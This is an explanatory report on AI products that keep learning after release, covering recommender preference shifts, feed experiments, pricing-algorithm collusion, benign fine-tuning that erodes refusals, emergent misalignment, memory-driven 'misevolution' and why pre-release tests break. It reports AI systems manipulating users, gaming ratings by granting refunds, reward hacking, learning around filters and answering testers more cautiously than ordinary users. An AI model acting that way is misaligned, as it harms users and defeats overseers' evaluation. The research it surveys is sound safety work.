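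The basic learning algorithm defected, as intended. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate, although nobody had changed the reward. Those that happened to cooperate scored higher, so the procedure copied them. Q-learning, another simple algorithm, kept cooperating in three of five runs without this selection.

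This result matters for products because companies also compare versions and keep the best. If a company runs several versions of a feed for a month and picks the one with the most engagement, it may pick a version that changes its users, even if each version was designed only to predict the next click.

The team also simulated a news service in which showing a topic always increased readers' interest in it, and readers came back more often when they liked the top article. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience and its tastes faster. Typically, only one type of reader remained after a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a recommender seems to need to be fairly capable to take advantage of its influence on readers.

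Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any investment it made. This worked well in the small game but not in the news simulation.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied recommenders designed to plan ahead, which more companies now want. Simulated users gradually adopted tastes that were convenient given what the recommender offered. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so the recommender could get more engagement from them. The paper compared a myopic recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. It scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: their tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the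 tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes (engagement) | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored highest on engagement, the only one of the three measures that a company would normally track. It did this by driving users' tastes towards one spot, and the items they ended up choosing were worth nothing to them by their original standards. The myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree.

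In the last version, the reward also included scores based on the other two sets of tastes. This kept users' tastes much closer to what they would otherwise have been. Engagement fell by about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. The penalised recommender got less engagement than even the myopic one. A company might well refuse to give up that much engagement.

Their method does have the practical advantage of estimating shifts in users' preferences before release. The team trained a model of users only on logs of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to train and compare recommenders. Some of the model's estimated scores were considerably off, but it still ranked the recommenders correctly. Nobody could check such estimates against real people's true preferences.

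Both simulations assume that the algorithm can influence people, and Carroll and colleagues designed theirs so that manipulation would be rewarded. The simulations show what algorithms do when they can change people and are rewarded for it, but not how easily real people change.

### Earlier preferences or later ones?

The penalty treats a change in taste as suspect, but people also change for good reasons, and sometimes use a product because they want to change. In a later paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's preferences a system should serve if it can alter them.

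In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. By his original preferences, the first exposure is worth −100. It turns him into a believer, and from then on he values each further one at +100. If showing him nothing scores 0, converting him over *H* steps scores

−100 + 100(*H* − 1)

which is positive as soon as *H* is greater than 2. A system that adds up what Bob thinks at each moment will therefore convert him, and afterwards he will approve. Collecting fresh feedback doesn't correct this, because the new Bob asks for more of the same.

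A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. A system with a short horizon favours clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly because they may lead a system to avoid clickbait.

The numbers also don't determine whether the influence is acceptable. Suppose the system gives Bob piano lessons instead, and he hates the first one but loves the rest. The calculation is the same, but most people would be glad the system kept giving him lessons.

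Another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man called Derek who wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life if he became one. The two cases help to show the problems with the eight possible standards that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Judge the system by | Why this is appealing | The trouble with it |
|---|---|---|
| What the person wants at each moment | They are the one living through it | Converting Bob pays |
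| What they want at the end | Hindsight is often wiser | Bob's earlier objections count for nothing, so converting him pays even in a single step |
| What they wanted at the start | Changing their mind doesn't change the standard | It can lock people into old views, or keep Derek in a life he dislikes |
| What they would have come to want without the system | It allows for ordinary changes of mind | It gives up on helping them improve on that, and can still push Derek into poetry |
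| What they want at each moment, with any influence on their preferences forbidden | It rules out manipulation | Often the system can do little or nothing |
| Only the effect of the next step | The system can't plan to change anyone | It can still favour clickbait, and the system is less capable |
| One set of preferences picked as the right one | It works if the choice is right | Someone has to choose, and pursuing those preferences can still lead the person away from them |
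| Every set of preferences they might come to have, all of which must rate the system at least as good as no system | No version of the person loses out | Often only doing nothing passes, as in Bob's case |

Existing products already reflect some of these answers, though usually nobody chose them. Carroll and colleagues argue that a recommender trained on long-term engagement comes closest to the first, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers resembles the second, since people rate an answer after it has affected them. On this view, flattery raises ratings by influencing the people who give them.

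The last standard, that every version of the person agree, is the most attractive for products that people use to change themselves. A beginner and a fluent speaker would both approve of a good language course, so the course passes even though it changes its students. But the standard also gives a veto to preferences that may not deserve one. A heavy drinker who wants to go on drinking could block an app that helps him stop. The standard would work better as a warning sign than as a rule. If the people a product has changed are pleased but their earlier selves would have been appalled, someone should look at how the change came about.

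Carroll and colleagues don't expect a neat solution. They point out that their examples are hard even with complete knowledge of everyone's preferences, which no company has. But they are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

### Do feeds change people's views?

Milli and colleagues' survey showed which posts Twitter's algorithm favoured and how users felt about them, but not whether the posts changed anyone's mind. To find that out, researchers have to alter some people's feeds and check whether their opinions change.

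In the first large experiments of this kind, during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. This changed the political content they saw and reduced their use of the apps, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. In related experiments, removing reshared posts or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources also had no detectable effect on either.

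Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer an explanation. If an algorithm has already had a lasting effect, switching it off will change little. In the summer of 2023 the researchers paid active US users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the team could study the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

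Among people who had been on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative positions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans care about, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. On a combined index of policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, although that part of the sample was about three times as large. Neither switch affected party loyalty, hostility between parties or well-being.

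The lasting effect seems to come from the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more conservative activists, some users followed them, and those accounts would stay in their feeds if they returned to the chronological setting. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that switching the algorithm on led to 60% more posts from conservative accounts in users' chronological feeds. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) supports this mechanism with a field experiment during the 2024 US election. Young Americans' policy views shifted to the left when researchers gave them an incentive to follow progressive-minded video creators.

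If this is right, a company can't fully undo the effects of a learning loop by restoring an earlier checkpoint. That would reset the ranking, but users would still follow the accounts they had chosen and hold the opinions they had formed.

The main weakness of Gauthier and colleagues' study is that participants had chosen their original setting. People who had opted out of the algorithm may react to it differently from people who never did. The result held when the team adjusted for differences such as age and education, but they couldn't adjust for personality. The study also covered only one platform in one summer, with an algorithm that favoured one side.

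Surveys of individuals may miss effects on the debate as a whole. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) used existing data to estimate how a chronological feed would change who engages with whom on X. It estimated that the debate would become less segregated, because users would spread their attention more evenly over the prominent accounts they already engaged with. The calculation assumed that users would see only prominent accounts they had already reposted. The result is compatible with the finding that individuals were no less hostile to the other side.

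A feed can also change people for the better, though perhaps not by much. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 US election. It tested five alternative rankings, including one that moved up posts showing qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another that added news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

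Taken together, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the effect offsets two or three years of growth. For an individual, the effect is tiny, at about 0.03 standard deviations. The team found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents or support for political violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by about 20 seconds on Facebook and rose by about as much on X. The experiment covered only desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones, which probably weakened the effect.

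Together, these experiments suggest that ranking can modestly shift political views on some questions, but that deep loyalties rarely change within weeks. None of them tested whether a feed had learned to change people because doing so earned more reward. X's algorithm could have shifted opinions by selecting popular posts, even if it gained nothing from the shift itself. The danger posed by the long-term recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation is therefore plausible but has not been observed.

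### Do chatbots make people lonelier or more dependent?

The evidence on chatbots is more mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial with 981 people that measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The kind of chatbot and conversation that participants were assigned made no significant difference. Those who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this doesn't show that it harmed them, because people may use it more when they are already lonely.

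In a trial at the University of British Columbia, 296 first-semester students each spent two weeks either texting a random fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal. A much larger experiment, from the economic research network CESifo, followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports its finding that chatbot conversations may leave people lonelier even if they enjoy them.

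*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reached the opposite conclusion about apps designed for companionship. The studies may disagree partly because researchers asked at different times how people felt. Li, a researcher on the Canadian trial, told 404 Media that people do feel better right after talking to a chatbot, and compared this to eating candy, which is pleasant each time but can be unhealthy as a habit.

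These trials compared using a chatbot with doing something else, or one kind of chatbot with another, but not a chatbot that learned from its users with one that stayed the same. The timing still matters for a chatbot that learns, because ratings usually arrive during a conversation or just after it. A chatbot rewarded for good ratings would be rewarded for making a lonely user feel better that evening, and the reward would be no lower if she had stopped calling her friends by the end of the month.

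## How are ethical limits set, and do they hold while the product learns?

A company that doesn't want its chatbot to draw a lonely user away from her friends needs a limit that holds even when breaking it would earn better ratings. The company can build that limit into the reward, the learning algorithm, the list of possible actions, a separate filter or the choice of training data. Some of these methods work better than others when the reward favors breaking the limit, and some limits weaken as the product learns.

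### Penalties, constraints and prohibitions

Suppose a shopping app learns which of two messages to send. A plain reminder earns $1.00 on average, and a countdown ("Sale ends in 10 minutes!") earns $1.60. But 12% of countdowns lead to a purchase the customer regrets, compared with 2% of reminders.

The engineers could subtract a penalty from the reward, say $8 for each regretted purchase. A reminder is then worth $1.00 − $0.16 = $0.84 and a countdown $1.60 − $0.96 = $0.64, so the app learns to send reminders. But a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty. Before Christmas, countdowns start to earn $2.60, which leaves $1.64 after the penalty, and the app switches to sending only countdowns.

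*Constrained optimisation* fixes the amount of harm instead of its price:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the reward, C is the harm, and d is the highest average harm the engineers allow. Suppose d is 5%. If the app sends countdowns in a share *q* of cases, the rate of customer regret is 2% + 10% × *q*, so *q* can be at most 30%.

Learning algorithms often handle the constraint through an expression called the *Lagrangian*:

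L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

The policy π tries to make this as large as possible. The multiplier λ works like the $8 penalty, except that the algorithm keeps adjusting it:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(E[C] − d))

where η is a small step size. When harm exceeds d, the price of harm goes up, and when harm is below d, the price comes down. A countdown brings in an extra $0.60 and an extra 0.10 regretted purchases, so the two messages are equally attractive when λ is $6. The multiplier hovers around that value, and about 30% of messages are countdowns. At Christmas, when a countdown brings in an extra $1.60, λ climbs to $16 and the share returns to about 30%.

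The engineers could also delete the countdown from the list of messages. The product then couldn't send it, whatever it was rewarded for, just as an Airbnb price can't go outside the host's range.

| Limit | Countdowns sent normally | Countdowns sent at Christmas | Regretted purchases at Christmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | All | 12% |
| Fixed penalty of $8 | None | All | 12% |
| Constraint of 5% | 30% | 30%, once λ has adjusted | 5% |
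| Countdown deleted | None | None | 2% |

The constraint has weaknesses that the table doesn't show. Customers get too many countdowns while λ is still too low. The limit also applies only to the average, which would still be 5% if a tenth of customers regretted 32% of messages and the rest regretted 2%. An algorithm that can tell customers apart will concentrate the permitted harm on those from whom it brings in the most money, who may well be people who are easy to pressure. Regret is also hard to measure, so C is usually a proxy too.

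Deleting an action gives the firmest guarantee, but only for actions that somebody thought to list. If the app writes its own messages, "Only two left!" may have the same effect as the countdown. *Shielding*, a method from reinforcement learning research, goes further by checking every proposed action against a formal rule and replacing those that break it. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that neither shielding nor constrained optimisation transfers cleanly to general-purpose models. A formal rule against exploiting a user's grief is very hard to write, unlike one against prices over $200.

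### Filters and bars on learning

For a chatbot, companies therefore often rely on a filter, a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it. A filter can stay the same while the model changes, but the number of harmful answers that reach users also depends on how many the model produces. If 1% of the model's answers are harmful and the filter catches 95% of those, users see 5 harmful answers in every 10,000. If learning raises the harmful share to 20%, they see 100 in every 10,000, even though the filter still catches 95%.

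Training on ratings can also teach the product to get around its filter. Only answers that pass the filter can earn a good rating, so training may reward harmful answers that the filter misses and make the product more likely to give answers of that kind.

A bar on learning limits which data a product can learn from. A keyboard can ignore password fields, and a chatbot's maker can leave children's conversations out of training. This reliably keeps the excluded records from changing the product, but it doesn't control how the product behaves. The product may also learn the same thing indirectly. If a shop bars its software from learning who is pregnant, the software may still learn that people who buy unscented lotion respond to advertisements for prams.

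### Who sets the limits?

Companies set most of these limits because they control the software. They can set them quickly and precisely, but they can also relax a limit that turns out to be expensive.

Professional rules bind the people who use a product. A doctor who uses a learning tool still owes patients confidentiality and sound treatment, whatever the tool recommends. These duties protect patients only if a doctor stands between them and the software, and a teenager talking to a companion app has no professional in that role.

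The law can impose limits that companies would not choose themselves. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

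The words "the objective, or the effect" matter for a product that learns because they mean a company can break the rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques because training on human feedback can be gamed. Something similar happened in Williams and colleagues' experiment, in which a chatbot learned to encourage a few simulated users to take drugs.

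Many practices fall outside the ban because it requires significant harm, probably including the shopping app's countdown. Proving that a feed changed a particular decision is also difficult. Article 5 doesn't specify what engineers should build, so someone still has to turn it into a constraint, a filter or a shorter list of actions.

### Exploration as an experiment on users

A learning loop has to explore by trying out options on real people. If 100 million people open an app each day and it explores with 1% of them, a million people take part in a small experiment daily. Doctors need a patient's consent for research, but companies seldom ask for consent before such tests.

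Facebook's emotional contagion study made this a public issue in 2014. For a week in January 2012, Facebook had left some posts with positive words out of certain users' feeds, and some posts with negative words out of others'. The experiment covered 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts went on to write slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones. Those who saw fewer negative posts did the reverse. The effect was tiny, about one emotional word per thousand.

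The objections were mostly about consent. The researchers had treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where one of them worked, had decided that its ethics board need not review the study, because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal that published the paper later added a statement of concern that the study may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Facebook set up an internal review process that October.

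Defenders of the study replied that Facebook changed its ranking all the time, and that measuring the effects was better than not knowing them. This is a fair point about learning loops generally, since a company that never explored would still affect its users but would know less about how. It supports running careful experiments, but doesn't justify leaving users uninformed. The possible harm also matters. When Netflix tries out a randomly chosen picture that its staff have approved, a member may at worst skip a film she would have liked. A chatbot that explored different answers to someone in a crisis could do far more damage, so it should explore only among answers that would each be acceptable.

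### High prices that nobody agreed on

Actions that are acceptable individually can produce an unacceptable result together. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market and found that they learned to keep prices high, even though nobody had told them to and they couldn't communicate.

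The algorithms used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with one number for every combination of situation and action. The situation was the pair of prices that two firms had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 numbers. After each period, the algorithm updates the number for the price it has just charged:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α[profit + δ × (best Q in the next situation)]

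The learning rate α determines how much the latest result counts, and δ, which was 0.95, determines how much future profit counts. At first the algorithms mostly chose prices at random, but over time they increasingly relied on the table. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 sessions, and each session ran until both algorithms had stabilized.

Each firm had a unit cost of 1. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a monopoly would have charged about 1.92. The algorithms usually settled on prices between these two, and the two firms gained roughly 70 to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have brought. In a typical setting, two firms gained 85% of it, three firms gained 64%, and four gained 56%.

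The high prices lasted because undercutting was unprofitable. When Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. If profits in that market were in dollars, each firm would earn $34 per period at the monopoly price. A firm that undercut its rival would earn $41 for one period, a gain of $7. If the rival responded with the competitive price, both would earn $22 in the next period, so even one period of retaliation would cost the first firm $12, more than it had gained.

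The simulated firms needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn this. If prices changed once an hour, a million periods would take 114 years. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned much faster in some of its runs. But *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most of the experimental evidence comes from Q-learning, and that there is no sign firms widely use it to set prices. More competitors reduce the problem, though perhaps not completely. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes a simulation in which profits fell quickly as firms joined but remained slightly high even with ten.

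The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did, according to the review of research in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) puts the increases in this market at 9 to 28%. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how those stations set prices, and they couldn't see how the software worked. Their results are consistent with the software having learned to coordinate prices, but don't prove that it did.

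Managers who agreed on such prices would be breaking competition law. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that without an agreement, the same prices are generally lawful in the United States, even if autonomous algorithms produce them. In one criminal case, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote software to carry out the agreement. US cases from 2026 also involve links between competitors. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reported in November that the Justice Department had proposed a settlement with another large landlord in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, and that a group of states could pursue their own claims.

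Since January 2026, California has prohibited using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade (Arnold & Porter, 2025), and plaintiffs now have to allege less to bring a case (National Law Review, *Algorithmic Pricing Risk*, 2026). Two firms whose separate algorithms learn to avoid undercutting each other, as in Calvano and colleagues' simulation, would probably still fall outside this law. New York's law on rents went further, but a federal court has blocked part of it, according to PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026).

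A technical limit isn't straightforward either. A regulator might bar pricing software from reacting to rivals' prices, which would prevent the retaliation that Calvano and colleagues observed. But *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows that high prices can arise even when the algorithms haven't learned to retaliate. A limit on profit margins would target high prices directly, but someone would have to decide what margin is fair.

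### Deliberate steering and ordinary drift

A limit that works at release may weaken once users start to change the product. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that it said would get smarter through conversation. Users got Tay to post racist and other abusive messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company blamed a coordinated attack by a small group. It had tested Tay and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not for this one. Some of the worst messages only repeated what users had written, so Tay is a better example of users steering a product than of a product learning much from them.

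A company can defend against steering by limiting how much any one account affects the product, or by not learning from new accounts. These measures don't help against *benign drift*, in which ordinary use changes the product without anyone intending harm. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations and gets worse at reasoning about patients' privacy.

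Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how drift might gradually weaken a coding assistant's refusals. Some users object to a refusal by saying they are security professionals, and many of them are. Suppose 95 out of 100 people who object have a good reason. All 100 are satisfied if the assistant gives in, including the 5 it should not have helped, and none are if it keeps refusing. A reward based on user satisfaction therefore always favours giving in, and the data never include the people those 5 harm.

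### Harmless training can weaken refusals

That scenario is hypothetical, but experiments have shown that training can weaken refusals even when the data contain nothing about refusing. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes an early result in which fewer than 100 training steps on standard instruction data sharply reduced refusals in Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues reported a much larger test in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026). They made 138 versions of eight open chat models by training the models on ordinary data. In 84 versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Before the training, one Llama model refused to explain how to rob a bank. After 200 training steps on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions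 and answers, its answer began "1. Plan the heist".

Whether training weakened refusals depended heavily on the data. With the lighter form of training, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 versions, while school mathematics problems did so in only one of seven models. Results also varied by chance, as three runs with the same model and dataset differed by a median of 5 points in harmful compliance, and by as much as 26. A company might therefore repeat an update that had been safe and get a different result.

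For each original model, Cao and colleagues also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied it unchanged to the new versions. It still worked almost perfectly in all 138 when applied to the activity at the end of the user's request. When applied to the activity just before the answer began, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weaker refusals. The models still carried the information that a request was harmful, but it had less influence on the answer.

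These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and fixed datasets rather than live feedback. They are still relevant to products that retrain on their users' conversations, because everyday conversations are more like the Alpaca dataset than like mathematics problems.

### When a bad habit spreads

Training a model on one task can also make it behave badly on unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained unmentioned security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or disturbing answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before this training. For example, when a user said she was tired of her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. With the newer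 GPT-4.1, the rate of such answers was about 50%. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

In control experiments, models did not become misaligned when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a class on security. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. The misaligned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone could miss the problem.

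A coding assistant that learns from accepted suggestions will pick up some flaws, because programmers accept code whose weaknesses they don't notice, though no product is likely to learn only from flawed code. Reward hacking may be a more realistic route to broader misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites experiments, including some in a company's real training environments, in which models that learned to cheat on their training tasks became misaligned more broadly. Composer learned to exploit loopholes in its reward, though no published evidence shows that this affected the rest of its behaviour.

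### Agents that learn from their own records

An agent can lose safe behaviour without any change to its parameters. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues had a coding agent solve ordinary programming problems for three rounds and save what it learned as written strategies. With these strategies in its context, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The researchers call such unintended changes *misevolution*.

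In a second experiment, a simulated customer-service agent kept a record of its past actions and customers' ratings. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds. Then it granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. A single highly rated refund was enough to cause this, whereas the damage from retraining a model's parameters built up gradually.

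Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models hand-written records in which a harmful shortcut had worked well. The models took the shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average, and never without the records. Since the researchers wrote the records to be tempting, the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found in tests of seven models that stored experience could weaken refusals, though the effect on Claude 4.5 Sonnet was comparatively small.

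In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens as an assistant accumulates ordinary memories. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes about a diabetic patient. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant includes the first patient's details in its reply. To isolate the effect of memory, they tested the same requests at different stages of accumulation and counted a failure only if the same model had answered safely without memory.

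Failures generally became more common as memory grew. In simulated offices, failure rates reached 30 to 50% with designs that searched the whole history, but the test used requests that had already caused trouble in a trial run. The rate stayed at about 10 to 20% with a design that kept only recent exchanges. The team also tested agents that work on a user's computer, using Claude and GPT-5.4 models. Routine notes made these agents more likely to expose passwords and keys, though the effect was smallest with Claude Opus 4.6, and no agent ever pointed out the problem.

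### Can developers keep control of what a product learns?

Before release, a company can choose its training data, remove tasks that reward cheating, and train the model on its ethical limits last. The central worry in 2026 about continual learning is that a product loses these advantages when it learns in use. In effect, it is trained again on whatever its users ask for, and nobody selects the examples. A sales assistant that learns from successful deals may get better at pressuring people, and Betley and colleagues' results suggest that this can affect its other behavior in ways its maker would not predict. If many copies of an agent share a memory, one copy's bad conclusion can also spread to the rest.

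Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that a safe model could accidentally unlearn its safety training. They add that this depends largely on how companies build continual learning. So far, the evidence for lasting changes in a model's general values comes from deliberate training in laboratories, not from products in use.

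One option is to limit how far updates can change the product. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping a model within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Choosing that distance is difficult because a small change in parameters can cause a large change in behaviour. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, adjusting a small set of added parameters for 200 steps raised one model's harmful compliance from under 1% to over 34%. A limit on behaviour, such as a minimum share of harmful requests that the model must refuse, would be more useful, but it would cover only the behaviour that someone measures. For memory, the design that kept only recent exchanges was in effect a limit on updates, and it worked fairly well, though it forgot things the user might want it to remember.

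Another approach is to keep what the product learns in readable text, which is easier to check and correct than parameters. But a dangerous note may look harmless. For example, "Customers who get refunds give high ratings" is true and even useful, but it could lead an assistant to grant refunds just to raise its ratings. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that, before the model answers, checks which memories the system has retrieved. It caught 97 to 98% of the failures, though roughly half or more of its alarms were false. That may be tolerable if a false alarm only means the assistant answers without its memory.

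Developers could also repeat the training on limits with every update. Cao and colleagues' probe suggests this might work, because a model that still separates harmful requests from harmless ones may need only to relearn how to act on the difference. But when Shao and colleagues gave a model extra safety training after it had trained itself, its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below where it had started. Telling the coding agent to treat memories as references and not as rules helped more, raising its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, but this was still far below the original 99.4%. Repeated training can also hide a problem. *Knowingly Wrong* cites work in which, after later harmless training, emergent misalignment no longer appeared in general tests but persisted on prompts that resembled the original training data.

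The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes separating the parts of a system that enforce limits from the parts that learn. Today's language models have no such separation internally, since the same parameters hold both skills and safety training. But limits can already be enforced outside the model, at least for actions that people can list. For example, a customer-service agent without the authority to refund more than $50 cannot refund $500, whatever it has learned about ratings.

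## Why do tests made before release say less about a product that keeps changing?

A refund cap outside the model still works after the model changes. But a company learns most of what it knows about its product from tests, and each test examines one version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual process, in which a developer hands over a model, evaluators test it and write a report, and the developer releases that same model. This process assumes that, given the same input, the product has the same chance of producing each possible output today and next year, for one customer and for another. Pacchiardi and colleagues call this assumption *temporal and user invariance*.

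Tests made before release assume that the product people use will behave like the one that was tested. For a finished product, this holds until the maker issues a new version, which testers can then test. It doesn't hold for a product that keeps learning, because its behavior can change after the test and can come to differ from one user to another.

### Two patients, two answers

Software that learns in hospitals shows both problems. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2022) uses *diachronic evolution* for change in one copy over time and *synchronic variation* for differences between copies in use at the same time.

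Suppose a hospital uses software to judge how dangerous a case of pneumonia is. In March, the software recommends admitting a patient with asthma. In September, a doctor enters the same details for a similar patient, and it recommends sending him home. A real system once learned to class pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because fewer of them had died in the past, but they had died less often only because hospitals had treated them more intensively. That system made the mistake before anyone used it on patients, but one that keeps learning could pick up the same misleading pattern after it has passed its tests.

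Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, imagines a doctor who works at two hospitals with the same diagnostic software. Each copy has learned from its own hospital's patients. The doctor enters identical symptoms and medical histories at both and gets two different diagnoses. This could happen even if both copies had learned from the same patient data, because the order in which a system receives data can affect what it learns.

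Such differences can be useful, since a copy that has adapted to local patients may serve them better. But to know whether the product was safe, a regulator would have to monitor every copy. Hospitals could remove the differences and make the product easier to test by using *federated learning*, in which they jointly train one shared model while their records stay on site. Hatherley and Sparrow point out that this requires expensive equipment and common data formats, and that a model fitted to everyone may work worse for groups who are a minority overall but common at one hospital.

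### How many versions would testers have to examine?

Composer's training cycle took about five hours. If a product released a checkpoint every five hours, it would release 1,752 a year (24/5 × 365). A two-week evaluation of one checkpoint would finish about 67 checkpoints later.

Personal memory multiplies the number of versions to test. If a million users each have a different memory, a year's checkpoints produce about 1.75 billion combinations of checkpoint and memory, even if no memory changes. Before release, testers would also have to consider memories that don't exist yet, and just 20 yes-or-no facts about a user allow more than a million possible memories.

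Most of these combinations will behave almost identically, so nobody needs to test them all, but it is hard to know which ones matter. For example, testers could not have used a release test to identify the one refund that changed the customer-service agent in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

Repeating the tests has problems too. In the 2026 talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan argues that current evaluations cost too much to run continually, and that a model may adapt to tests it meets repeatedly. This can happen if the product learns from test conversations as it does from any others. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a product might come to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of testers and answer them more cautiously. Its test results would then improve without any change in how it treats ordinary users.

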